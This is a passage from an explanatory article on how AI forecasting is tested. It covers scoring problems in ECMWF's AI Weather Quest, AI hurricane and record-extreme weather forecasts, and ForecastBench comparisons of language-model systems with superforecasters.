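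The problem is greatest for rainfall, since most of ERA5's rainfall data comes from short model forecasts rather than from rain gauges. The data-driven models also did best on rainfall, and some of their advantage may come from having learned to predict ERA5's rainfall values rather than the rain that actually falls. In a model description that ECMWF published, a team that used PoET wrote, "We only evaluated against ERA5, the competition targets." ECMWF also compares the forecasts with other datasets, including the satellite-based rainfall record IMERG, but these comparisons don't affect the ranking. The models' advantage on rainfall would be much more convincing if they also did best when evaluated against IMERG.

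ECMWF also has overlapping roles, since it runs the competition, produces the outcome data, enters its own team and supplies the forecasts that MicroDuet corrects. ECMWF researchers Joshua Talib, who helps to run the competition, and Jakob Schloer, who leads the AIFS team, also co-wrote Guan and colleagues' paper on MicroDuet. ECMWF publishes the scoring code and all the submitted forecasts, so anyone can check the results.

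### Thirteen rounds

A period's ranking is based on only 13 weeks. A model exactly as good as ECMWF's dynamical model, with an even chance of beating it each week, would still win at least 10 of the 13 weeks about 4.6% of the time. Among 60 such models, about three could be expected to do so by luck.

Talib and colleagues used 26 weeks in their comparison, which is better. But they treated the weeks as independent in their test, although weather patterns can last for several weeks. They also chose the best model of each type after seeing the scores, which favours lucky models. That choice is more of a concern for the data-driven models than for MicroDuet, which won in both autumn and winter after years of good backtest results.

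The large number of grid points helps much less than it seems to, because neighbouring points have similar weather. If n points have an average correlation of ρ with one another, their mean is about as reliable as the mean of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent points. With 29,000 points and an average correlation of just 0.01, that is about 100. A finer grid would hardly raise the number.

Both Talib and colleagues and Schloer and colleagues take this into account by treating each week as a single case when they test overall scores. Maps of skill are harder to interpret. Schloer and colleagues found that AIFS forecast temperature significantly better than the dynamical model in regions of Europe and Asia, and significantly worse in parts of the tropical Pacific. They tested each grid point separately at the 90% level, so about one in ten would show a significant difference even if the two models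 were equally good. Neighbouring points tend to give similar results, so chance can produce patches on the map that look like real differences. Schloer and colleagues caution that their maps are noisy.

Teams can also change their models between periods. To appear in a period's final ranking, they must submit forecasts from the same model every week, but ECMWF sees only the probabilities and has to rely on the teams to follow this rule. Each forecast is still fixed at least two weeks before the target week, so changing models doesn't make the test less prospective, but scores from several periods measure a team's continuing work rather than the quality of one fixed model. Requiring a forecast every week prevents ranked teams from skipping weeks that look difficult. ECMWF's *Advisory Board Meeting #6 Summary of results* (2026) records that teams with technical problems could send missing forecasts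 by email, and that the board discussed allowing one missed week per period.

### Changes for the second year

The second year began on 12 November 2026, after a transition period in the autumn, and its first scores are due on 18 December. Under ECMWF's *Terms and Conditions for the AI Weather Quest*, the competition now has no fixed end date. Teams can still enter up to three models and forecast the same three variables at the same lead times, but the second year adds two new things to forecast.

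The first is the phase of the Madden–Julian Oscillation, which describes where in the tropics its rain is strongest. The phases form a cycle, and the oscillation can also be inactive, so the outcomes can't be ranked from lowest to highest. The competition therefore scores these forecasts with a Brier skill score over all the phases. The second is the number of days with tropical storms in selected ocean basins, forecast in three ranges instead of five. Storm outcomes come from an international archive of storm tracks rather than ERA5.

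The leaderboards will also give regional scores and label each model as data-driven, hybrid or post-processing. Post-processing models, such as MicroDuet, correct dynamical forecasts. ECMWF plans to add an average of the data-driven models as another benchmark. This would be harder to beat than climatology, because an average of several models often scores better than most of the individual models.

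In the first year, ECMWF published weekly maps of the forecasts but released the data only after each 13-week period. According to its newsletter, ECMWF will now release the forecasts as soon as each round closes. Outsiders and competing teams can then use them while they are still current. The week that is 26 to 32 days away in one round is 19 to 25 days away in the next, so a team can download everyone's forecasts for that week, average them and submit the result a few days later as part of its own forecast. That would be a sensible way to forecast, but the team's score would no longer measure only its own model.

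## Hurricanes and record-breaking weather: forecasts beyond the training data

A prospective test guarantees that the outcome was not in a model's training data, but the outcome may still closely resemble others that were. AI weather models learn from about 40 years of global records, which contain hundreds of hurricanes, so few of next year's hurricanes will differ in kind from those in the training data.

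The kind of generalization a good forecast shows therefore depends on the event. A hurricane of ordinary strength on a common path is another instance of a familiar pattern. A storm or heatwave can be more extreme than anything in the record, and the climate can change so that even ordinary days differ from those in the training data. Live tests so far have mostly measured skill on familiar patterns, and most of the evidence on the other two cases comes from experiments and backtests. All the models in this section are specialised for weather forecasting.

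### The 2025 Atlantic season

Google DeepMind introduced a hurricane model in June 2025. It was trained on global weather data and 45 years of records of tropical cyclones, which include hurricanes and typhoons, according to Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025). The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) used AI models in its daily work for the first time that year. After the season, *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) compared DeepMind's forecasts with the NHC's official ones and with the leading dynamical models.

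The forecasters start a new forecast every six hours and can't wait for slow models to finish, so the comparison uses each model's latest available run, shifted to match the storm's current position. The baseline is a statistical model based on how past storms behaved and what the present storm is doing. It contains no information about the surrounding atmosphere. These are the average errors in the position of the storm's centre, converted to kilometres:

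| Lead time | Forecasts | DeepMind | Official | ECMWF | GFS (US global) | HAFS-A (US hurricane model) | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 170 | 49 | 58 | 70 | 85 | 84 | 164 |
| 2 days | 135 | 77 | 91 | 121 | 146 | 133 | 354 |
| 3 days | 103 | 123 | 151 | 190 | 238 | 198 | 544 |
| 4 days | 78 | 207 | 211 | 234 | 410 | 269 | 699 |
| 5 days | 59 | 321 | 312 | 323 | 671 | 334 | 794 |

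And these are the average errors in the maximum wind speed, in km/h:

| Lead time | Forecasts | DeepMind | Official | ECMWF | GFS | HAFS-A | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 174 | 17 | 17 | 27 | 24 | 20 | 25 |
| 2 days | 137 | 23 | 24 | 45 | 37 | 29 | 42 |
| 3 days | 104 | 27 | 27 | 55 | 48 | 30 | 57 |
| 4 days | 78 | 32 | 32 | 60 | 56 | 38 | 65 |
| 5 days | 59 | 41 | 38 | 65 | 60 | 40 | 69 |

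DeepMind's three-day forecasts had a position error 18% lower than the official forecast's and 35% lower than that of ECMWF's dynamical model. At five days, they no longer had a lead. Their wind speed predictions were about as accurate as the official ones. The NHC's forecasters could look at AI forecasts before issuing their own, so the official forecast isn't a purely human benchmark.

These averages are less reliable than the number of forecasts suggests, because each comes from at most 11 storms. The Atlantic had 13 named storms in 2025, and DeepMind's model was not available for the first two. Long-lived storms also count for more. Hurricane Melissa lasted from 21 to 31 October, long enough to account for about 20 of the 59 five-day forecasts. A difference of 9 km at five days is therefore not meaningful.

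DeepMind's lead on position at two and three days is more convincing because it also appeared in the eastern Pacific, where DeepMind had the lowest error of any model or official forecast from two days onwards. At five days its position error there averaged 162 km, against 207 km for the official forecast and 252 km for ECMWF. Its wind forecasts there were less impressive, with a five-day error of 31 km/h against 22 km/h for HAFS-A. That comparison leaves out the first five storms of the season, including Hurricane Erick. The official forecasts badly underestimated Erick's rapid strengthening before it hit Mexico.

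Early results from the 2026 season are similar. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports figures from James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief, for storms up to 6 September. DeepMind had the most accurate track forecasts in the Atlantic, eastern Pacific and central Pacific, ahead of the official ones. The Atlantic season usually peaks around 10 September, so these figures cover only the first part of the season.

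### Hurricane Melissa

Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica on 28 October 2025, came closer than any other storm that season to exceeding the historical record. Its peak winds equalled the strongest known in the Atlantic, according to The Watchers' (2026) summary of the NHC's final report. But DeepMind's training data covered cyclones worldwide, and several Pacific storms have had stronger winds.

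Five days before landfall, when Melissa was still a tropical storm, the NHC forecast that it would strengthen rapidly to Category 4 on the five-step hurricane scale. A day later, the NHC forecast a major hurricane over western Jamaica, and the position was off by only about 20 km. According to slides from NOAA, the NHC's parent agency, DeepMind's track forecasts for Melissa were equal to or slightly better than the official ones, and far better than those of any other single model.

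Other AI forecasts did less well. According to ECMWF's *Newsletter #186*, the centre's AI system and its dynamical model both predicted too early a turn north in forecasts from 20 to 22 October, and were still doing so around 25 October. But both also gave a wide range of possible tracks, which showed that the forecasts were uncertain. The US GFS model repeatedly predicted that Melissa would head out to sea. Gizmodo quotes a meteorologist who put its average five-day error for the storm at more than 800 km. Whether a model used physical equations evidently did not determine how well it forecast Melissa.

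### Why tracks are the easier part

A cyclone's track depends mostly on the large-scale winds around it, which are ordinary even when the cyclone is extreme. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, give this as the reason AI models forecast tracks much better than strength. A model may therefore forecast a record-breaking hurricane's track accurately because its training data included similar winds.

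A storm's track can also be rare. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) examined Pangu-Weather, an early AI model, on storms from 2020 to 2024. Pangu-Weather predicted tracks better than the dynamical models on average, but worse for typhoons that abruptly changed direction, such as Khanun in 2023. Because there are few such storms, these failures have little effect on a season's average error.

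Wind speed is harder to forecast than track, and the AI models differ widely in how well they do it. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that in the 2025 season, ECMWF's AI model forecast tracks better than ECMWF's dynamical model did, but its intensity forecasts showed essentially no skill. The dynamical model's intensity forecasts had hardly any either, as the table shows. Global models of both kinds are too coarse to capture the small core where a hurricane's winds are strongest. DeepMind's model was trained on cyclone records as well as global weather maps, which probably explains much of its advantage.

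### Removing the strongest storms

Researchers can make a known hurricane unprecedented for a model by removing similar storms from its training data, so they can test the model without waiting for a record-breaking hurricane. Sun and colleagues did this with FourCastNet, an early AI weather model that takes little enough compute to train many times. They call an event a "gray swan" if it is physically possible but absent from the record.

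Sun and colleagues trained the model on five datasets. The full set was the ERA5 reanalysis from 1979 to 2015. For the second, they deleted every moment when the air pressure at sea level fell below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics. Lower pressure means a stronger cyclone, so this removed roughly all storms of Categories 3 to 5, along with a quarter of the data. The third set, a control, left out a random quarter of the data but kept all the strong storms. The last two sets each left out strong storms from only one ocean. They trained five copies of the model on each set and tested all 25 on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 that counted as Category 5 in ERA5, with pressures below 970 hPa.

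| Training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Everything | Fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
| Random quarter removed, strong storms kept | About the same |
| All strong tropical storms removed | Pressure barely fell below 980 hPa |
| Strong storms removed from the western Pacific or North Atlantic only | Clearly better in that ocean than with all of them removed; many storms well below 970 hPa |

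The control did as well as the full version, so the smaller amount of data can't explain the failure. When a forecast started from a storm stronger than any in the training data, the model weakened it back towards the range in that data. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, nearly all of the 255 forecasts from both the full version and the control reached Category 5 pressures. The version trained without strong storms kept Lee above 980 hPa for all five days, and nothing in its output indicated that the forecast was wrong.

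Standard scores would not have revealed this, because all three versions were about equally accurate on global weather, tropical weather and weak cyclones, and they predicted similar tracks for the Category 5 storms.

The results from single oceans are more encouraging. A model trained on strong typhoons in the Pacific could apply some of what it learned to the Atlantic. The training data also still contained plenty of winter storms from outside the tropics, which can have equally low pressure, but these didn't help the model forecast strong tropical cyclones. Winter storms draw their energy from temperature contrasts between air masses, while tropical cyclones run on heat released by condensing water.

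This is strong evidence about FourCastNet because the researchers controlled the only difference between the models they compared. It is weaker evidence about the next record hurricane, because FourCastNet had to extrapolate from Category 2 to Category 5, whereas a model trained on the full record would have to forecast a storm only slightly stronger than many in its training data. Sun and colleagues expected other AI models to fail in the same way because they learn in a similar way. Hassanzadeh repeated the warning about newer models, including DeepMind's GenCast, in remarks reported by Smart Cities Dive (2026), which included no figures.

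*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) reports a different result for rainfall. Its model, StormGen, was trained on data that excluded the 96 most extreme storm periods, including Hurricane Harvey. StormGen then generated 32 possible storms for each excluded period, and many were more extreme than any in the training data. A generative model can therefore produce values outside its training range. But StormGen received each storm's initial rainfall and an instruction to generate an extreme storm, while a forecaster also has to work out whether the storm will become extreme.

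### Record heat, cold and wind

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested forecasts on real record-breaking weather instead of altering the training data. For each point on a global grid and each calendar month, they took the highest and lowest temperatures and the highest wind speed in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017. Anything beyond those values in a test year counted as a record. In 2020 they found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records over land.

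The study compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution dynamical forecast. Across all days, the AI models were mostly more accurate. For record-breaking weather, HRES was more accurate at almost every lead time, most clearly in the first few days. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they were, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the old record was broken. Tests on 2018 showed the same pattern.

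Zhang and colleagues also tested a version of GraphCast that its developers had fine-tuned on ECMWF data from 2016 to 2021, a period that includes the test year. This flaw in the comparison should have favored GraphCast, but HRES still did better, which strengthens the finding.

The number of records is misleading, however, because a single heatwave can break thousands of them at neighbouring points and on successive days. Most were also records only for their place and month. A temperature of 40°C is extraordinary in London but not in Seville, and a global model is trained on data from both. Sun and colleagues' results suggest that a model can apply what it learns from one place to another. The 2020 records were therefore closer to the models' training data than a Category 5 storm was to the altered FourCastNet's.

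### Is the average forecast too mild?

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, object that the comparison was unfair. Developers train models such as GraphCast to minimise the squared error. The forecast that minimises this error is the average of all the outcomes that are still possible, so it is milder than the most extreme of them. HRES simulates a single future, which can be as extreme as the real one.

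An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that temperatures at some place vary around normal with a standard deviation of 5°C. A dynamical model's forecasts vary just as much and have a correlation of 0.9 with the outcomes, and everything follows a normal distribution. The squared error is then smallest if somebody multiplies each forecast departure from normal by 0.9. This adds no information and removes none:

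| | Dynamical forecast | Same forecast × 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error, all days (root mean square) | 2.24°C | 2.18°C |
| Average forecast when it is 15°C above normal | 13.5°C above | 12.15°C above |
| Average shortfall on those days | 1.5°C | 2.85°C |

The shrunken forecast is slightly better overall but much worse on the extreme days. It always falls short by 19% of the departure from normal, compared with 10% for the original, so the shortfall grows with the size of the extreme. Zhang and colleagues took a very similar pattern as a sign that AI models can't extrapolate. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) also uses a mathematical argument to trace the underestimation to the training objective and the data rather than to the type of neural network.

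Selecting days by their outcome also creates the forecaster's dilemma, so Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison on cases where both forecasts had exceeded the record, and got the same result. They also raised and lowered the forecasts step by step and counted the hits and false alarms at each setting. HRES did better than GraphCast on this test too, and because shrinking alone should make little difference to it, this is their strongest evidence that HRES forecasts records better. However, Wessel and colleagues cite two studies from 2026 in which recalibrated AI forecasts contained more information about extremes than dynamical ones. It is still unclear whether AI models that issue a single number can forecast extremes as well as dynamical models do.

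### Newer models on record heat

Probabilistic AI models avoid the problem by producing many possible futures, as dynamical ensembles do. Wessel and colleagues tested two from Google, WeatherGen (a version of GenCast) and WeatherNext 2, on land temperatures in 2022. They compared them with ECMWF's 50-run dynamical ensemble and a statistically corrected version of it, using the same baseline years for records as Zhang and colleagues.

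| | ECMWF ensemble | Corrected ensemble | WeatherGen | WeatherNext 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier skill score against ECMWF for heat records, 3 days ahead | 0 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Heat records hotter than every run | 39–45% | 9–16% | 11–21% | 9–17% |
| Records observed for each one forecast | 1.48 | 0.72 | about 0.95 | 0.97 |

The first row is the fairest because it counts every day, including false alarms. The last row shows that the AI models' probabilities for records were close to calibrated, while ECMWF's were much too low. In London on 19 July 2022, the temperature was higher than in any of ECMWF's runs from 12 and 36 hours before. The AI models had assigned substantial probability to temperatures near the actual one.

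The AI models' advantage depends partly on which dataset the forecasts are scored against. Wessel and colleagues used ECMWF's operational analysis, its best estimate of the current weather, which contained 795,818 heat records in 2022. ERA5 contained 622,799, and only 317,268 were in both. When they scored the forecasts against ERA5 instead, the AI models' lead shrank, and ECMWF's ensemble was better on records at some hours. Against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, the AI models were still ahead, but by a smaller margin. WeatherNext 2's Brier skill score for records was 0.10 at 72 hours and 0.19 at 84 hours.

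This backtest covered only one year and one variable, temperature, which is smoother and easier to forecast than rain or wind. The results don't show how the models perform when a record is broken by a wide margin, and Wessel and colleagues don't rule out limits to extrapolation. *Beyond the record* (2026) examines more extreme events and also disputes the claim that AI models generally fail beyond historical extremes. Zhang's team told Physics World that it was now testing probabilistic models too.

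### Newer models on cyclones

The gap has narrowed less for cyclone winds. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) ran a backtest on 178 cyclones of at least hurricane strength, 53 of them from 2025. They compared each model's set of possible positions with the storm's actual path. Only 41 of the 2025 storms appeared in recognisable form in enough runs of every model to be included. For about 90% of those 41, FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, put a higher probability near the true position than ECMWF's ensemble did.

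The strongest winds in FGN's and GenCast's forecasts were still too weak, while those in ECMWF's ensemble were closer to the operational analysis. Both AI models were first trained on ERA5, which underestimates cyclone winds, and later training on better data did not remove the bias. A model that accurately reproduced ERA5 would make even hurricanes like those in its training data too weak, so the bias does not show a failure to extrapolate. The models did get the relationship between wind and pressure nearly right. The rank correlation was −0.83 for FGN and −0.88 in the analysis.

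Chalumeau and colleagues mention another benchmark, TCBench, in which a US dynamical ensemble had better probabilistic track scores than the AI ensembles tested. TCBench used different storms, seasons and scoring methods.

### A changed climate

In a warmer climate, conditions everywhere differ from those in a model's training data. *WIND* (2026), which presents an AI weather model of the same name, describes how existing AI models started from an artificially warmed atmosphere drift back towards the climate of their training data as the forecast runs. WIND's developers prevent this by holding the global average temperature at the warmer level during the run.

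The drift matters less for a three-day forecast. Each forecast starts from an up-to-date estimate of the atmosphere, which already includes the warming, and the model has little time to drift away from it. Sun and colleagues cite work that found fairly robust short-range skill under climate change. Those starting estimates usually come from dynamical models, as *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) points out, so an AI model's success in a warmer year depends partly on those models.

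A live season can measure the early, gradual loss of accuracy as the climate warms, though it can't test how a model would perform in a much warmer climate. Zhang and colleagues note that AI models tend to become less accurate as the test year moves away from the training years. If a developer entered the same version of a model every year for a decade alongside a retrained version, the growing difference between their scores would show how fast the old training data was becoming less useful.

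### Fixing the categories before the season

A season's average error combines all these cases and mostly reflects familiar weather. Organisers of a live test could instead publish, before the season starts, how far each possible outcome would be from the training record. For heat, every forecast could include the probabilities that the temperature will exceed the local 99th percentile, the local record, and the local record plus 2°C. For cyclones, the thresholds could be wind speeds, including the highest recorded in the same ocean and worldwide.

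A Brier skill score for each threshold, calculated over every day or storm in the test, would then show at which thresholds the forecasts no longer have skill. Wessel and colleagues also took their thresholds from historical data, but they applied them to a year that had already ended.

The rules would have to name the dataset used to decide outcomes, because few of the 2022 heat records appear in both ECMWF datasets. Developers would have to declare their training years and data sources, including any later fine-tuning, so that others could tell which events are unprecedented for their model. Each score should be reported with the number of separate storms or heatwaves it covers, as well as the number of forecasts.

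Such a test could produce useful results for heat within a year or two, since heat records are now broken often. It would take longer for hurricanes. If storms break an ocean's wind record once in 20 years on average, the chance of seeing even one new record in five seasons is about 23%. Experiments like Sun and colleagues' can partly make up for this shortage of record storms. A developer could train a second copy of a current model without the strongest storms and use both copies to forecast the same live season. Every Category 5 hurricane would then be stronger than any storm in the second copy's training data, while the first copy would have been trained on storms of that strength.

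## ForecastBench and FutureEval: language models against skilled human forecasters

Earthquake and weather models each do one job, but language models can be asked about almost anything. Researchers therefore usually test them with questions on many subjects, including the weather, and compare them with skilled human forecasters. The two best-known tests of this kind are ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, and FutureEval, run by the forecasting website Metaculus. In this section, "model" means a language model, and "system" means one or more language models combined with search tools and other software.

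### How ForecastBench works

ForecastBench issues 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. A program generates 250 of them, called dataset questions, by filling in templates with figures from five public sources. Four of the sources cover armed conflicts, economic statistics, share prices and facts from Wikipedia. The fifth, a data aggregator called DBnomics, supplies temperatures. The other 250, called market questions, come from four websites where people bet on future events or estimate their chances.

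For each dataset question, a model gives up to eight probabilities, for dates 7, 30, 90 and 180 days ahead and 1, 3, 5 and 10 years ahead. For each market question, it gives only one. The organisers draw up the questions ten days before the deadline. In the design that Karger and colleagues describe, AI developers receive them only 24 hours before the deadline, which makes it impractical for people to write the answers by hand. The overall score is the average of the dataset and market scores.

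A new system joins the main leaderboard 50 days after it first submits forecasts, because it takes about that long to estimate accuracy reliably, according to *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger). A preliminary leaderboard lists systems after about ten days but scores only dataset questions. Accuracy estimates are still quite noisy after 50 days. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis of the benchmark's public data, cites the institute's finding that only about 70% of the systems in the top quarter on market questions stay there.

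### French thermometers

In 2024 Karger and colleagues sorted 6,402 questions by subject and put 98 of them, or 1.5%, under "Environment & Energy". These include all 52 questions from DBnomics, which are probably all about daily average temperatures at French weather stations, as the paper's examples from this source are. The other 46 come from the prediction sites, and some may be about energy rather than nature.

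The temperature questions count for more than you might expect from these numbers, because the organisers try to draw equally from each source. With five data sources, about a fifth of the dataset questions should be about French temperatures, which would make them about a tenth of the overall score. The leaderboard has separate columns for dataset and market questions but none for weather, so it doesn't show how well models do on the temperature questions. Anyone could calculate that score from the forecasts and outcomes the institute publishes.

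One question in the 2024 round was whether the average temperature at Abbeville, in northern France, would be higher on a later date than on 21 July, when the forecasts were due. A forecaster can answer many questions like this from the season alone, for example by knowing that mid-July is warmer than early March.

A rough calculation shows how far the calendar can take a forecaster. DBnomics' *Average temperature by day and by station for France* puts Abbeville's mean at 11.4°C, with a standard deviation of 5.7°C over all days since 2012. Suppose that single days vary around the normal value for their date with a standard deviation of 3°C. The rest of the variation must then come from the seasons, and a smooth yearly cycle of the right size runs from about 4.5°C in late January to 18.3°C in late July. Someone who knows only this cycle would give these probabilities that the later day will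 be warmer:

| Lead time | Forecast due 21 July | Forecast due 20 April |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 50% | 58% |
| 30 days | 42% | 79% |
| 90 days | 6% | 95% |
| 180 days | 0.1% | 54% |
| 1 year | 50% | 50% |

Over the first four lead times, this forecaster can expect a Brier score of about 0.14 in July and 0.18 in April.

A look at the thermometer helps too. If the due date turns out to be a hot 24°C, a day one week later will almost certainly be cooler. When the two days are otherwise independent and equally warm on average, the true probability q that the later one is warmer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, depending on how warm the first one is. The average of q(1 − q) is then 1/6, so a forecaster who knows the first temperature can cut the expected Brier score on the coin-toss questions from 0.25 to 0.17. (The temperature supplied with the Abbeville question was nine days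 old by the deadline, so a model would have to look up a newer one.)

A model that does well on these questions has combined a climate table with a recent reading. This is reasonable to test, but it is much easier than forecasting the weather. A weather forecast helps much only on the 7-day questions, and a system with a search tool can copy a published forecast.

A single warm spell over France can determine the answers to dozens of the temperature questions, but Karger and colleagues assume in their significance tests that all questions are independent. They acknowledge that this could make their results look more certain than they are, but expect the variety of question topics to keep the effect small.

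### Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

Forecasts based on the same knowledge of the seasons scored 0.14 in July and 0.18 in April. The 0.04 difference is twice the 2025 gap between the best language model and the superforecasters, people with a proven record in forecasting tournaments. Superforecasters have answered only one round of ForecastBench, in July 2024, and newer models have answered only later rounds, so the two groups' raw scores can't be compared.

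For dataset questions, ForecastBench estimates how hard each question was by assuming that

Brier score = constant for the forecaster + difficulty of the question

and fitting both terms to everyone's scores at once. Forecasters who took part in several rounds link the rounds together. Here is an invented example:

| | July questions | April questions |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.10 | – |
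| Old model | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| New model | – | 0.17 |

The new model's raw score is 0.07 worse than the superforecasters'. But the old model scored 0.06 worse in April than in July, so the April questions are treated as 0.06 harder. With that adjustment, the new model would have scored about 0.11 in July, which is 0.01 worse than the superforecasters.

This works only if the old model was equally good in both rounds. Suppose outdated knowledge worsened its April score by 0.02. The questions were then only 0.04 harder, and the superforecasters' real lead is 0.03. According to Dominus, ForecastBench reduces this risk by leaving models out of the difficulty estimates once they are more than a year past their training cutoff. But the links between rounds still get longer every month, and even GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, shared no questions with the superforecasters.

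For market questions, the main leaderboard uses a simpler adjustment. ForecastBench subtracts the Brier score of the market price on the day the forecasts were due, so a negative adjusted score means the forecaster beat the market. On the 57 of their market questions that had resolved by August 2026, the superforecasters had a raw score of 0.083 and the market had 0.100, which gives an adjusted score of −0.017.

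Since March 2026 the leaderboard has shown all this on another scale, the Brier Index:

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100

A forecaster who always says 50% scores 50 on the index, and one with perfect foresight scores 100. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds originally described the index as strictly proper in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*. A reader objected that for a single question it reduces to the absolute error, which rewards exaggeration, and the Forecasting Research Institute published a correction. This does not affect the ranking, because the index puts forecasters in the same order as their average Brier scores.

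Index values from different dates are not comparable, though. The superforecasters' market score fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although they had made no new forecasts. ForecastBench adds the average difficulty of all market questions back to the adjusted scores before converting them to index values. Dominus calculates that this average rose by 37% over those months.

### From a clear human lead to a statistical tie

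In the 2024 round, 39 superforecasters and 500 members of the public answered 200 of the questions. The superforecasters' median forecast had a Brier score of 0.096, and the public's had 0.121. The best language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.122 with the market prices in its prompt and 0.136 without them. Adding news articles did not help.

This result partly measured agreement with the crowd, because the organisers scored forecasts on unresolved market questions against the website's latest crowd estimate. One question asked whether the Cavendish banana, which is under attack from a fungus, would fall below half of world exports before 2035. The crowd's estimate was 48%. A forecaster who copied that number has a perfect score of zero as long as the estimate stays there, but once the question resolves, the score will be 0.27 if the answer is yes or 0.23 if it is no.

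The gap then narrowed faster than the institute's central projections. In autumn 2025, Bastani and colleagues reported difficulty-adjusted scores of 0.081 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for GPT-4.5, and projected that language models would match the superforecasters in November 2026. In March 2026, Kučinskas and colleagues moved the date to May 2027, partly because a linear trend on the new scale is not linear on the old one. Both projections had margins of error of a year or more.

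In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for current information, collects forecasts from several language models and uses another model to combine them. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a difference like the one observed would occur by chance 41% of the time (p = 0.41). For entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, the p-values were between 0.14 and 0.16. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. On the preliminary leaderboard, which includes dataset questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters.

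A high p-value can mean either that two forecasters are equally good or that the test is too small to separate them, and half of the humans' overall score depends on only 57 resolved market questions. The institute itself cautions that the margins of error overlap substantially, that the ranking may shift as more questions resolve, and that the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

### Is the human score out of date?

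The sharpest criticism has come from Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions to governments and businesses and so has a commercial interest in the comparison. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the institute compares constantly improving models with human forecasts collected only once, in July 2024. The institute agrees that this is a weakness and says the statistical link to the 2024 forecasts becomes less reliable with time. It announced a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no results had appeared by early December.

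Good Judgment also argues that the 2024 study did not show superforecasters at their best, because they worked largely alone, with too many questions and too little time. This is only partly right, since Karger and colleagues gave them nine days and, about halfway through, let them see and discuss one another's forecasts. But each question had about eight superforecasters on average, while Good Judgment says it assigns at least 16 to even a basic job and lets them update their forecasts as news arrives. The study therefore probably did not test the strongest way of using superforecasters.

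Chance could also favour the AI models. New entries arrive every two weeks, and one superforecaster quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* points out that with enough attempts, one will eventually pass the human score by luck. Something like this may have happened in March 2026, when four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard, but three had dropped back by mid-April. A single lucky entry is less likely to explain the 17 entries in July, although entries from the same developer tend to succeed or fail together.

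### Do data questions favour machines?

Language models have an obvious advantage on dataset questions, where it helps to look up hundreds of data series and work out base rates. Developers also know the question templates and can practise on them, while the superforecasters were seeing them for the first time. The institute accepts that language models may have an advantage here, so it gives more weight to Cassi's result on market questions, which often require judgment about one-off events.

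Good Judgment replies that many market questions are effectively data questions. One of its examples is whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, which is also one of the few ForecastBench questions about nature that don't concern temperatures in France. By mid-July, a forecaster can largely answer it from the month's temperatures so far and the records of earlier years.

Superforecasters are the wrong comparison for temperature questions. Good Judgment points out in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that nobody would have hired them to predict next month's temperature in a city, because meteorological models do that. If AI beat those models, it adds, "that is a genuine story". ForecastBench can't show whether this has happened, because it doesn't include a weather service's forecasts. A language model that beat the superforecasters on Abbeville's temperature might still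 do worse than the seasonal table above if the current temperature were added to the table.

### What the market price is worth

Language models on the main leaderboard have access to the market price for each market question, and several have copied it. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts, and that 26 of its 122 forecasts matched them exactly. The superforecasters also saw the prices, and one wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

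Weaker systems score much higher when they are given the market price. ForecastBench runs its own models twice on the same questions, with and without the price. Dominus calculates that without it these models had a typical Brier Index of 51.5 on market questions, barely better than answering 50% every time. With it they reached 68.1. Copying the price unchanged would have scored 70.9, so on average the models' changes to it made the forecasts worse.

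Dominus also reports that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the price they were given, and that none did significantly better after correcting for the 527 tests. This description is slightly inaccurate because the test uses the benchmark's adjusted scores, which compare each forecast with the price on the due date, while the prompts contain a price from ten days earlier. The newer price is more accurate (a Brier score of 0.077 against 0.084), and a system that relied only on the prompt did not have it, so the older price is the fairer comparison. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 (75%) scored no better than they would have by copying the older price.

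Cassi's system and the superforecasters are the main exceptions. Their adjusted scores were −0.022 and −0.017, and each would be significantly better than even the newer price if it were the only entry tested. Dominus argues that it is fair to test each one alone, since other people had singled them out before the analysis began. But the institute had singled out Cassi because it led the leaderboard, which was based on many of the same questions, so some of its margin is probably luck.

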